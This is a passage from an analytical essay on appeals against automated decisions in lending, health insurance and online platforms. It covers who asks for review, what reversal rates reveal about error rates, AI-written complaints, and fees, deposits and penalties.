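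Effort deters people at each step. KFF describes insurance appeals as complicated and time-consuming for both patients and doctors. Users of the Appeals Centre have to open an account and fill in a form, and they have six months to do so if they are contesting a suspension. Bad design can also make the effort pointless. The European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta's appeals process made it hard for users to explain why they disagreed or to send supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied breaking the law. In December 2026 it committed to making complaint handling more accessible, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Stroebele Romero (2026) argues in *Meta bessert oberflächlich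 nach* that the changes do not solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions.

Delay matters less for a first complaint than for an outside dispute. Facebook and Instagram took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints in the first half of 2025. The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average to decide an outside dispute. By then, a post about a recent election is no longer useful, and a suspended shopkeeper may have moved her customers elsewhere. A patient who is refused urgent treatment may accept a cheaper alternative or pay for the original treatment herself, and in either case the refusal is recorded as uncontested.

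Fear of retaliation is very hard to see in such figures, because a worker who is afraid to object looks the same as one who agrees. This fear probably matters most when the person must keep dealing with the deployer. A rejected borrower can try another bank, but a courier who challenges a deduction from this week's pay depends on the same app for next week's orders. People who are unsure of their case may also fear a lawful penalty, such as the DSA's sanction for repeated unfounded complaints.

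Asking for human review can also require people to hand over more personal data than the original decision did. In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, disclosed that an attacker had breached an outside customer-service provider. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their identity documents exposed, including photos sent in to appeal decisions about their age. An adult whom an age check had wrongly classed as a child therefore had to take a risk to correct the mistake that correctly classed users did not face.

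After a breach like that, someone may reasonably prefer to stay locked out. The deployer could reduce the risk by letting people hide details the reviewer doesn't need, such as the document number, and by deleting the image after the decision. It could also accept other evidence. But the reviewer needs some evidence, and in a dispute about identity or age it will nearly always be sensitive.

### Whose requests are missing

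Huq's warning that social advantage may drive appeals more than merit does can't be tested with the main sources of figures. Medicare Advantage insurers report their totals by contract, and Facebook's tables sort complaints by the rule applied. Neither source gives the income, schooling or disability of the people who asked. There is better evidence about the obstacles to requesting review, several of which are harder for some groups to overcome.

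Language is the easiest factor to see. The Appeals Centre accepts forms in seven of the EU's 24 official languages. Lithuania and Slovakia were among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per head, along with Belgium, Cyprus and Malta, even though the forms are in neither Lithuanian nor Slovak. The language limit ought to reduce requests from countries where few people write any of the seven well, but in a small country a few energetic filers can raise the rate a good deal. One of the most active organisations is digiQ, a Slovak association that submits disputes about hate speech. Its staff can presumably fill in a form in English, but a Slovak teenager who has been insulted may not be able to.

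The language of a post also affects whether its author needs to appeal. Meta reports that in early 2025, the share of automated removals on Facebook that it later undid ranged from about 6% for Slovenian to nearly 25% for Maltese. These rates depend partly on who complains, so they don't measure errors directly. But if the software makes more mistakes in some languages, people who post in those languages need appeals more.

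A form excludes people who can't read or operate it, whatever language it is in. The dispute bodies that wrote to TikTok asked it to bring its notices into line with the European Accessibility Act, which sets requirements for making digital services usable by people with disabilities. Vocabulary can also be a barrier. Earlier KFF research found that a quarter of insured American adults had trouble understanding particular terms their insurer used. A patient who isn't sure what "prior authorization" means would find it hard to argue that the insurer applied the criteria for it wrongly.

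Appeal rules in the United States also put poorer patients at a disadvantage, whatever their own abilities. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Privately managed plans under Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, have no such step, so a patient who loses the first appeal must find out about any further one and start it. These patients are the least able to pay for refused treatment themselves, and the figures on them are the most limited. Uniform federal reporting on these refusals is new for Medicaid plans, which don't have to publish the number of appeals.

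Organisations can make up for some of this. The Appeals Centre reviewed content in more than 1,000 disputes from three campaigning groups, and user groups helped to make March 2026 its busiest month. A union could file appeals for suspended couriers, as doctors already do for patients. But this help tends to depend on an organisation existing and taking an interest, so a person who has an unusual grievance, or whom no group represents, still has to write the appeal alone.

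### What to conclude from a low rate

Low uptake alone doesn't show that people have little interest in human review, even if only one refusal in nine leads to an appeal. Someone who doesn't appeal may be a spammer who was caught, a patient who accepted a cheaper treatment or a courier afraid of losing work. A channel that few people use is also cheap to run, since the deployer pays reviewers mainly for the cases they receive.

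The argument that review corrects errors also holds when few people ask for it. In the lender example, people appealed fewer than one refusal in ten, and review still removed far more mistakes than it made. But low uptake does show that a right to ask is not enough. Half of the wrongly refused applicants in that example never asked, so no reviewer could have helped them.

Getting more people to appeal does not always help. Suppose the lender advertises its appeals and receives 20,000 more, of which 10% concern wrong refusals, the same share as among all refusals. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time would correct 1,800 wrong refusals and overturn 1,800 correct ones, at a cost of 600,000 euros. The lender would do better to tell each applicant which facts it relied on, because applicants who spot an error, such as a debt that isn't theirs, would then have a reason to appeal that correctly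 refused applicants lack.

The right remedy depends on why people don't ask for review. Better notices help those who don't know they can ask, and a shorter form helps those who find asking too much work. Neither helps much when a worker is afraid to be seen complaining. Mandatory review is better for that worker because it doesn't single anyone out as a troublemaker. The Platform Work Directive takes this approach to suspensions.

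Review can also become mandatory after a first request. Medicare Advantage insurers upheld about 19% of the refusals that people appealed in 2024, which implies that some 90,000 cases went on to the independent reviewer automatically. DSA users, who have to ask again, took about 15,000 disputes to outside bodies after platforms had rejected more than 27 million complaints. A refused hospital stay matters more than most deleted posts, so the automatic step can't account for the whole difference. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this step may also make insurers consider first appeals more carefully, because they know that an outsider will see every refusal they uphold.

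When it is unclear why people didn't ask for review, a random audit can help find out. An insurer could have independent doctors re-examine a random 1,000 of the 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed, and ask those patients why they didn't appeal. If the doctors found 20 mistakes, that would suggest about 72,000 among all the unappealed refusals, and better notices might reach many of those patients. If they found 300, that would suggest that more than a million patients had gone without treatment the insurer should have approved, and it would be hard to defend reviewing refusals only when patients complain.

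## What reversed decisions show about a system's error rate

In 2023, patients and their families sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a model that predicts how much care someone will need after leaving hospital. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company uses the model to refuse care to Medicare Advantage members despite knowing that it has a "90% error rate". In September 2026, posts spread presenting that figure as breaking news. Potter (2026) replied in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the case was nearly three years old and had survived a major challenge.

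The complaint alleges that more than 90% of appealed refusals are overturned and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a figure it takes from a study of a different kind of insurance. If both numbers were right, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 refusals, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

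People who appeal are not a random sample of people who were refused. Shavell's case for appeals depends on this, since he expects the victims of mistakes to appeal more often than others. In the lender example, reviewers reverse 4,950 of the 9,500 appealed refusals, a reversal rate of 52%, although only 10% of all refusals are wrong. With the improved model, the reversal rate is 17% and the error rate is 1%. The reversal rate can also be lower than the error rate. If reviewers reject nearly every appeal, even a very inaccurate system will have a low reversal rate.

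### A lower bound on mistakes

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) show in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that reversals can set a lower bound on a system's error rate. The three work at Meta and write about platforms that remove posts, but their main argument applies to other deployers too. Let *D* be the number of automated removals, *R* the number that the platform reversed on appeal, and *F* the number that were wrong under the platform's own rules. If every reversal corrects a wrong removal, then *R* can't be larger than *F*, so the error rate, *F*/*D*, is at least *R*/*D*.

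This holds whoever appeals. If only the angriest or best-educated users bother, *R* will be small and the bound will be loose, meaning far below the true error rate. But it will still be a lower bound. To estimate the error rate from appeals, a researcher would need appellants to resemble everyone else. The lower bound needs no such assumption, though it does need four others:

- Each reversal belongs to one of the *D* decisions, and the platform counts it once. Dividing this month's reversals by this month's removals breaks this rule, because some of the reversals concern earlier removals.
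- The reviewer had the same evidence as the system.
- The reviewer applied the same rules just as strictly. A platform that restores posts whenever it is in doubt breaks this rule.
- The reviewer was right to reverse the decision.

Some reversals will fail these tests. For example, a platform may restore a post as a goodwill gesture or because it has changed its policy. If ε is the share of reversals that were not real admissions of a mistake, then *F* is at least (1 − ε)*R*. This bound still holds if some appeals are wrongly rejected, since those rejections only make *R* smaller.

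A deployer can compare this bound with its error budget *b*, the share of wrong decisions it has said it will tolerate. It has missed its target if

(1 − ε)*R*/*D* > *b*.

Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that has an error budget of 3%, makes one million removals and reverses 47,000 of them. The budget allows 30,000 mistakes, so the platform can have met its target only if at least 17,000 of the reversals (36.2%) were not real admissions of error.

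Even that margin may not be safe for a very accurate system. With the lender's original model, 450 of the 4,950 reversals (9%) are mistaken. With the improved model, reviewers see mostly correct refusals, and 495 of their 945 reversals (52%) are mistaken. A deployer with a strict target should therefore measure ε. Agarwal and colleagues suggest having someone who doesn't know the outcomes judge a sample of successful appeals again under the original standard.

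The deployer doesn't have to wait for every appeal to arrive, because further reversals can only raise the count. A platform that will eventually reverse 47,000 decisions would pass 30,000 after about 64% of those reversals, and one that will reverse 150,000 would pass it after 20%. A serious failure could therefore show up long before the EU's six-month window for complaints closes.

Similar reasoning applies to wrong approvals, which seldom lead to appeals. A post is a confirmed miss if the platform had left it up, a user reports it, and the platform then removes it under the same rules. A platform with one million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses has caught at most 87.7% of the posts that broke its rules. This limit is valid only if the million includes every rule-breaking post that the platform removed by any route.

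The paper is purely theoretical, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test any platform. They accept that the check would be of little use if real reversals were far below error budgets everywhere.

### Refused treatment and missing documents

KFF found that Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals that people appealed in 2024. People appealed only 11.5% of refusals, so insurers overturned about 9.3% of all refusals, or about 380,000. If the four assumptions held, at least 9.3% of refusals were wrong.

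More detailed figures show how misleading reversal rates can be. The US health department's Office of Inspector General studied requests for skilled nursing care in June 2024 in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) adds the office's figures for two costlier kinds of care. The last two rows of the table cover traditional Medicare in 2022.

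| Refused service | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
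| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Refusals of medical equipment look more than twice as bad as refusals of ambulance transport when judged by successful appeals, but ambulance refusals look worse in the last column. Neither column shows which service has more wrong refusals, because nobody reviewed the 98.5% of equipment refusals that went unchallenged.

The watchdog also reports figures for naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict. Insurers overturned 97% of its skilled nursing refusals when people appealed. If people appealed these refusals at the overall rate of 18%, and the reversals were real concessions, then at least 17% of all naviHealth's skilled nursing refusals were wrong. That would be a serious failing, but it doesn't support a 90% error rate. The figures also don't show which refusals relied on the model.

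The assumption that both decisions rest on the same evidence is particularly doubtful in health insurance. As KFF points out, a successful appeal may mean only that the first request lacked a required document. In that case, the insurer may have been right both to refuse the first request and to approve the completed one.

A refusal that is reversed after an appeal with new documents may still have been wrong when it was made. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes a cancer patient whose insurer refused a CT scan, then reversed the refusal five weeks later after an appeal with additional information. A panel of doctors found that the original request had already contained enough information to justify the scan. An error count that leaves out every appeal with new documents would therefore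 miss some mistakes.

Insurers may also reverse refusals for reasons unrelated to the merits. Every refusal they uphold goes to an independent reviewer, and if the reviewer overturns it, the plan's public star rating falls. KFF suggests that an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to reverse a refusal rather than risk a lower rating.

A random audit avoids these problems because reviewers judge the original file. For its 2022 report, the watchdog hired doctors and experts in Medicare's coverage rules to examine 247 randomly chosen refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. An estimated 13.3% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules and so should probably have been approved (95% confidence interval, 8.9% to 19.3%). Insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed refusals that year, so using the reversal rate as the error rate would have overestimated it about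 sixfold. The 13.3% figure may itself slightly overstate the rate of improper refusals, because Medicare officials said insurers could add some clinical criteria of their own.

An estimated 2.8% of refusals were both wrong and reversed within three months, so appeals and the insurers' own corrections had fixed about one wrong refusal in five. In 2018, insurers overturned 86,193 of 1.5 million refusals, or 5.7%. The gap between 5.7% and 2.8% might mean that about half of all reversals were not admissions of error. It could also be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the 2.8% extends to 5.7%, or to the different periods the two figures cover.

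KFF reports that in 2025 large insurers overturned 47% of appealed refusals in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. We can't calculate lower bounds on error rates from these percentages without the number of appeals. The percentages also don't show that Medicaid plans make better decisions than Medicare Advantage plans.

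### Reversals on online platforms

In the second half of 2025, very large platforms reversed their original decisions in 39.1% (17.7 million) of the complaints they resolved under the DSA. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calls this rate the closest thing the law offers to a "self-graded error rate". But like the figure in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, it covers only the decisions that people contested.

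TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million. Those reversals are equal to between 2.7% and 4.2% of the 169 million to 259 million own-initiative enforcement decisions that TikTok recorded. This range isn't a reliable bound on TikTok's error rate, because the complaints and the recorded decisions don't cover the same cases.

Reversal rates also vary too much between services to support a simple ranking. The shopping site SHEIN reversed its decision in 93.5% of complaints, and YouTube did so in 9.6%. SHEIN may make many more mistakes than YouTube, but its sellers may also complain only when they have a good case, perhaps with a missing document to send in, or YouTube's reviewers may be harder to persuade.

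Outside dispute bodies appear to find far more mistakes. They decided 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025, 85.5% of them against the platform. The European Commission reported that outside bodies had overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of the year. The difference is unlikely to mean that platforms became so much worse in six months.

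Default decisions probably explain much of the difference. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe decided 88% of its disputes against the platform. Most of these were default decisions, made without seeing the disputed content. Where the Centre could review the content, it overturned 59% of decisions. A default shows that a platform failed to cooperate, but not whether its original decision was right.

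The 59% figure also has a selection problem, because the platform influences which content the Centre sees. The Centre could review fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible requests about account suspensions, and it overturned the suspension in 35% of the cases it could review. If platforms are more willing to send material when their case is strong, the share of wrong suspensions among all the eligible requests is higher than 35%.

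The share of decisions reversed also depends on which ones people choose to dispute. The Centre sided with the Slovak association digiQ in 84% of the disputes where it reviewed content that digiQ wanted removed, compared with 63% for all disputes of that kind. digiQ may pick its cases well, or platforms may be especially bad at recognising hate speech in Slovak. These figures can't show which explanation is right, but a platform can use them to decide where to look for errors.

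When an outside body rightly overturns a decision, it has found a mistake that the platform's own reviewers upheld. The platform's count of reversals doesn't include that mistake, so it remains a lower bound on the number of errors.

### An alarm that cannot give the all-clear

A deployer that handles requests for review therefore also collects evidence about its system. A cluster of reversals can show where the system fails, and a large enough number can prove that it has missed its target. In its study of skilled nursing, for example, the American watchdog treated the 95% reversal rate on appeal as a reason to look for breakdowns in insurers' first reviews and to be concerned about the refusals that nobody appealed.

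Outsiders can't yet do the same with platforms in the EU. The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of their software's accuracy and explain how they calculated them, but not to set a target in advance. It also doesn't define "accuracy", so a platform may count every removal it didn't reverse as accurate. Its complaint figures then can't contradict its accuracy figure, because both come from the same records. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish an error budget in advance, and that they also publish the number of decisions, the number open to appeal and the number reversed.

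A platform still needs a target, because comparing reversals with the highest error rate consistent with its own audit doesn't test quality. Suppose the number of wrong removals rises from 40,000 to 150,000 in a million. A sound audit will detect the increase, so its upper limit will rise too, and the reversals will normally stay below it. If they exceed the limit, the fault is probably in the audit or the records.

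A deployer can also easily suppress reversals. A platform that starts rejecting good appeals will have fewer reversals and just as many wrong removals. The check is also least likely to detect mistakes that affect groups who seldom appeal, so it protects them less. If a platform with a 3% error budget allows appeals against only 2% of its decisions, reversals can never exceed the budget, however bad the decisions are.

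A low count of reversals is not evidence that a system works well. Suppose a platform aims to keep its error rate within 3%, and it reverses only 10,000 of one million removals on appeal. Its error rate could be 1% or 20%. If auditors re-examine 1,000 removals chosen at random and find 15 mistakes, the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 2.5%, which is within the target. If they find 60, the platform has missed its target, even though few removals were reversed on appeal.

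Even a random audit can miss a system's errors. If the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a rule in the same way, the audit finds few mistakes and few appeals succeed. The HHS Office of Inspector General reduced this risk by using outside experts, and it counted a refused service as medically necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed.

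## Unfounded and strategic requests, and ways to limit them

Each review takes staff time, so deployers tend to see requests to review correct decisions as abuse. People use the word "abuse" for honest mistakes, strategic requests, repeated or mass requests, and choosing a more lenient judge. These harm others to different degrees.

### Four kinds of request that people call abuse

Someone makes an honest but mistaken request when they believe a correct decision was wrong. A loan applicant who has forgotten an old debt, for example, may think the lender confused her with somebody else. Her request costs the lender 30 euros of staff time, but she has done nothing wrong. Before the review, nobody could have distinguished her request from that of an applicant whom the lender really had confused with somebody else.

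A strategic request can be harmless too. A wrongly suspended courier who appeals only because he needs the money has made a strategic request, but also a well-founded one. A strategic request does harm when it overturns a correct decision, especially if the person lied to do so. In lending, the lender then loses money on a bad loan. In hiring, another applicant may lose the job.

Repeated and mass requests do harm mainly by delaying other people's reviews. The tenth copy of an appeal that a reviewer has already rejected contains nothing new, and somebody else has to wait while the reviewer reads it. But a large number of requests isn't always misuse. If a software fault suspends 5,000 drivers overnight, the platform should expect thousands of appeals.

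An opt-out also lets people choose the more lenient judge. Suppose the software would approve 2% of the applicants who should be refused, and the lender's staff would approve 10%. If weak applicants know this, they will ask for a human, and the lender will make more bad loans. Offering an appeal instead doesn't solve the problem, because weak applicants can try the software first and then the staff, which gives them a nearly 12% chance of approval. However, a courier whose face the software keeps misreading may also prefer a human check because he expects to pass it, and his choice prevents an error. The lender can find out how lenient its staff are by sending them a random sample of applications that the software also decides.

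### What the count of suspended complainants measures

Article 23 of the DSA lets platforms suspend the processing of complaints from people who often file manifestly unfounded ones. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 1,654,304 such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which 1,516,915 were at YouTube. It counts only 438 suspensions for unfounded notices (reports about other people's content).

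Google's figures for the previous six months cast doubt on this conclusion. Its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) lists no suspended YouTube users because, according to Google, YouTube does not restrict users' ability to complain. The report separately counts 114,362 suspended *appeals* about advertisements on YouTube. The 1.5 million may therefore be appeals about advertisements, many of them from the same advertisers, rather than people.

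Other figures are also consistent with bulk appeals by advertisers. In the first half of 2025, Google decided about 2.2 million complaints about YouTube, four-fifths of them about advertisements, and reversed about 870,000 decisions. For the second half, the tally has 7 million complaints but only about 670,000 reversals. However, a new EU reporting template may explain part of the change, and Google may have started suspending YouTube users in the meantime. Until Google explains the figure, it is not a reliable count of people.

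Excluding YouTube, the tally is about 137,000 suspensions. Some of these probably involve people or businesses, since Google suspended 40,355 users of its Shopping service for unfounded complaints in the first half of the year. In the same period, it reversed its decision in 73% of the Shopping complaints it decided. Most Shopping complainants had a good case, or at least one that Google accepted, so the suspensions are weak evidence about complainants in general.

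Google Maps does not accept repeat complaints, which is simpler than suspending the people who make them. But this rule wrongly shuts out people who find new evidence after their first complaint fails.

### Complaints written with AI

Writing a persuasive appeal used to take time and some skill. A person can now photograph a refusal letter and have an AI model draft the appeal.

The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, estimated from a small sample that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. It thinks AI can help people present their case if they are vulnerable or have difficulty writing. But some submissions were far too long, or cited laws and past decisions that don't exist, and caseworkers had to check them. Heavy AI use also led some people to become more entrenched in their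 positions and to escalate their cases to an ombudsman without good reason.

Professional representatives, who may take up to 30% of any compensation, use AI too. Some responded to a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages that contained several mistakes. Harris (2026), the service's chief operating officer, writes in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* that mistaken complaints about the service itself can slow its responses to everyone else.

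Other complaint bodies report similar problems. Australia's financial complaints authority told Capital Brief that it received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier, and that some AI-written ones were irrelevant or inaccurate. Ireland's data protection regulator has asked people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). A Welsh council has noticed that more complaints about care for adults and children are probably written with AI (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*).

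The researcher Chris Schmitz calls this trend "agentic flooding" and has collected 84 possible cases from 11 jurisdictions. A Ukrainian news report on the work, *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), gives two examples. Complaints to Britain's Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, and complaints to the US consumer finance regulator rose fivefold over the same period. In most of the 84 cases, numbers were roughly flat until 2022 and have grown faster and faster since. Schmitz does not claim that AI caused the growth. Some of the new requests come from people with legitimate claims that would have failed without AI.

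Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that governments often make procedures difficult on purpose to ration demand, and that AI removes this barrier. But difficult forms also keep out people with good cases, so if AI helps those people appeal, some of the increase in appeals corrects an old unfairness.

Requests have not increased in every channel. The share of Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. Complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service fell from 68,400 in the last quarter of 2024 to 47,300 a year later, while people were using AI more. In *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, Guy and Tomlinson (2026) note record backlogs at British tribunals that hear appeals against public bodies, but leave open what part AI has played in rising caseloads.

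### What cheap appeals do to the lender

Suppose AI tools make appealing so easy that 80% of the 10,000 applicants the lender wrongly refused now appeal, as do 40% of the 90,000 it rightly refused. The second column below shows the results if reviewers are still right 90% of the time. The third column assumes that reviewers may reverse a refusal only on documentary proof, which leads them to correct 60% of the wrong refusals they see and overturn 1% of the right ones.

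| | Before AI tools | With AI tools | With AI tools and documentary proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals by wrongly refused applicants | 5,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Appeals by rightly refused applicants | 4,500 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Cost of reviews | 285,000 euros | 1,320,000 euros | 1,320,000 euros |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 4,500 | 7,200 | 4,800 |
| Right refusals overturned | 450 | 3,600 | 360 |
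| Net reduction in errors | 4,050 | 3,600 | 4,440 |
| Cost per error removed | 70 euros | 367 euros | 297 euros |

With AI tools, the lender pays more than four times as much for reviews and removes fewer errors overall. The extra appeals get loans for 2,700 more wrongly refused people, but they also lead reviewers to overturn 3,150 more correct refusals. The change therefore helps overall only where a wrong refusal is clearly worse than a wrong approval, as it may be in a benefits office.

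The extra appeals also make a stricter standard for overturning decisions more attractive. Before AI tools, requiring documentary proof would have lowered the net gain, but with 44,000 appeals it raises the gain from 3,600 to 4,440. This works only if reviewers can recognise forged documents. If 10% of the rightly refused appellants succeed with forgeries, the net gain falls to 1,200.

These figures assume that the lender hires enough reviewers. If it can still pay for only 9,500 reviews and picks them at random from the 44,000 appeals, its staff will correct about 1,550 wrong refusals instead of 4,500. If it reviews every appeal with the same staff, the work will take more than four times as long. In both cases, other people's unfounded requests harm wrongly refused applicants, who either miss out on a correction or wait longer for it.

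### How appeals can reduce strategic behaviour

The right to appeal can also make people more honest beforehand, because they have less need to protect themselves against a mistake. Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega (2026) tested this idea on school assignment in *School Choice with Appeals*. In England, parents rank schools, an algorithm assigns the places, and parents can appeal free of charge to an independent panel. Parents lodged nearly 52,000 appeals for the 2024/25 school year, and panels upheld slightly under a fifth of those they heard.

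Under the Immediate Acceptance method of school assignment, each school first fills its places with children who ranked it first, and those places are final. Suppose a girl's parents prefer school A, but she has high priority at school B, next door to her home. If they rank A first and it rejects her, B may already have given its last place to a boy with lower priority who ranked it first. So her parents may rank B first even though they prefer A.

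An appeal that corrects such violations of priority makes it safer for parents to state their true preferences. They can rank A first, and if B then rejects their daughter in favour of a boy with lower priority, a panel will give her an extra place at B. Another method, Deferred Acceptance, keeps places provisional until the end, so a child with higher priority can still displace one who applied earlier. Parents then have no reason to hide their preferences, whether or not they can appeal.

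Cerrone and colleagues had 1,022 people play students in a laboratory experiment. In each of ten rounds, groups of seven competed for six places at three schools, and participants earned more for getting into a school they preferred. Some groups had no appeals. Others had strict appeals, which succeeded only if the student had a better claim than someone the school had admitted. A third set had probabilistic appeals, in which students without a better claim also succeeded 10% of the time.

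Under Immediate Acceptance, 28% of participants ranked the schools honestly when there were no appeals, and 39% did so with either kind of appeal. Under Deferred Acceptance, the share rose only from 29% to 32% or 33%, depending on the kind of appeal. A more cautious test, which treats each session as a single observation, confirms the effect of probabilistic appeals under Immediate Acceptance (*p* = 0.006) but leaves the effect of strict appeals uncertain (*p* = 0.122).

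Strict appeals also gave participants better places under Immediate Acceptance. About 60% of that improvement appeared in the initial assignments, before any appeal had succeeded, because participants ranked the schools differently. A deployer that counts only reversed decisions could therefore miss much of the benefit of appeals.

The participants used the appeals themselves less well. Under Deferred Acceptance with strict appeals, no appeal could succeed, yet participants filed at least one in 67% of the rounds in which they had the chance. Across the experiment, they also did not file about three in ten claims that were certain to succeed and worth filing. Filing took only a short typing task, so many participants probably tried their luck or misjudged their chances. Limits that assume people calculate carefully may not work well on such participants.

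The same could happen with automated decisions. A freelancer who fears that a lender's software will misread her irregular income may overstate it. She has less reason to if she knows she can explain her income to a person after a refusal. But the school experiment doesn't test this directly, because participants could misstate their preferences but could not lie to the people judging their appeals.

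### Fees and refundable deposits

Case numbers at the Financial Ombudsman Service provide some evidence on the effect of fees. Professional representatives now pay £250 for each case after their first ten in a financial year, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026). Consumers who complain themselves pay nothing. The Service says representatives used to withdraw or abandon many of their cases. Representatives brought 4,300 cases in the second quarter of the 2025/26 financial year, down from around 37,100 a year earlier.

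The fee doesn't explain the whole fall in the service's workload. The Independent's *Financial ombudsman sees steadier complaint levels after ‘extraordinary demand’* reports that the service also received fewer complaints about commissions on car loans. But the fee seems well aimed, because only firms that file in bulk pay it, not individuals. In FStech's *Complaints to Financial Ombudsman fall to lowest level in two years*, the ombudsman says more people, including vulnerable consumers, now bring their own complaints and keep all of any compensation.

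This fee wrongly deters people who need a representative for a small claim. A firm that takes 30% of a £600 award earns £180, which is less than the fee, so it may turn down even a strong case.

Charging affected people would wrongly deter those who can't afford the fee. A refundable deposit, which the deployer returns if the appeal succeeds, would cost people with good cases less. In the lender example, where an approval is worth 400 euros, an applicant who knows the lender was right to refuse her has a 10% chance of winning, so an appeal is worth 40 euros to her on average. With a 90% chance of losing a 45-euro deposit, she would expect to lose 40.50 euros, so she has no reason to appeal. A wrongly refused applicant would expect to lose only 4.50 euros.

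Most refused borrowers don't know which group they are in. An applicant with no information has an 18% chance of success, which makes an appeal worth 72 euros to her on average. With a 45-euro deposit, she would expect to lose about 37 euros, so she would still appeal. If everyone were like her, that deposit would deter nobody, and a 90-euro deposit would deter everybody, including all the wrongly refused. A deposit filters applicants by how confident they are, so it helps only if confident applicants are more likely to be right.

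Deposits therefore suit disputes in which people know the facts, such as whether a courier lent out his account. But a courier whose income has just stopped may not have 45 euros to spare. A deployer could let people pay later, and only if they lose, but might have trouble collecting the money.

### Stated grounds and penalties

Requiring people to say what they think is wrong with a decision involves no fee and shows the reviewer where to begin. It used to discourage people who had no grounds for a review, but AI can now produce plausible grounds for anyone. The requirement still deters some people who ought to appeal, particularly those who can't see their file and so can't name the mistake in it. A form should let them request a review just by saying that the result doesn't fit their circumstances.

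Limiting the length of appeals protects staff time better than requiring detailed reasons. If long AI-written appeals doubled the cost of a review to 60 euros, removing each error in the 44,000-appeal example would cost 733 euros instead of 367. A 300-word limit that still allowed people to attach documents would prevent most of that increase. The limit would mainly hurt people with complicated cases, so reviewers should be free to ask for more.

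Penalties work differently, because they can target lies. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models people who may misreport their situation to get a benefit, and an organisation that audits some of the reports. If a false report brings a payment *b*, the organisation audits it with probability *p*, and the penalty for a detected lie is *F*, lying is worth *b* − *pF* on average. Someone who would get nothing by telling the truth will be honest if *pF* is larger than *b*. To deter a lie worth 400 euros, a lender that checks one appeal in ten needs a penalty of more than 4,000 euros. If it checks half of them, the penalty only has to exceed 800 euros.

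Everyone in this model knows the truth about themselves, so nobody makes an honest mistake. Real applicants forget debts, misunderstand questions, and may send an AI-written letter without noticing a false statement in it. In *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*, the consumer group Which? warns that chatbots can invent information when people use them to complain. If the lender treats every false statement as a lie, it will scare off honest people who worry about making a mistake. It should penalise only statements it can show were deliberately false.

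Penalising people merely for losing would be worse. In the lender example, reviewers who are right 90% of the time would reject 800 of the 8,000 well-founded appeals, and the lender would then fine those applicants for appealing against its own mistake.

The DSA's suspensions avoid part of this problem, since a complaint can fail without being manifestly unfounded. Article 23 also requires platforms to consider what share of a person's complaints were unfounded and, where possible, what the person intended. But some people have to complain often because the software keeps misreading their posts. If reviewers misread the posts in the same way, as they might when someone writes in an unfamiliar dialect, these people's complaints will often fail and they may look like abusers. Google closes the complaints of suspended users without assessing them, so even an obvious mistake would stand.

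### Letting a second AI system sort the requests

A deployer could have another AI system read each appeal and pass on only the promising ones. Suppose this system passes 90% of the well-founded appeals in the lender example and 30% of the unfounded ones. Reviewers then see 18,000 cases instead of 44,000. They correct 6,480 wrong refusals and overturn 1,080 right ones, a net gain of 5,400 correct decisions at 100 euros each. This is better overall than reviewing every appeal, but no human reads the appeals of 800 wrongly refused applicants.

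The result depends on whether the second system makes different mistakes from the first. If it makes the same mistakes and passes only 30% of the well-founded appeals too, the net gain falls to 1,080. The Financial Ombudsman Service thinks automated sorting by financial firms could similarly filter out people with complex or unusual vulnerabilities. Those people may need a human reviewer most, because the first system probably had little data on cases like theirs.

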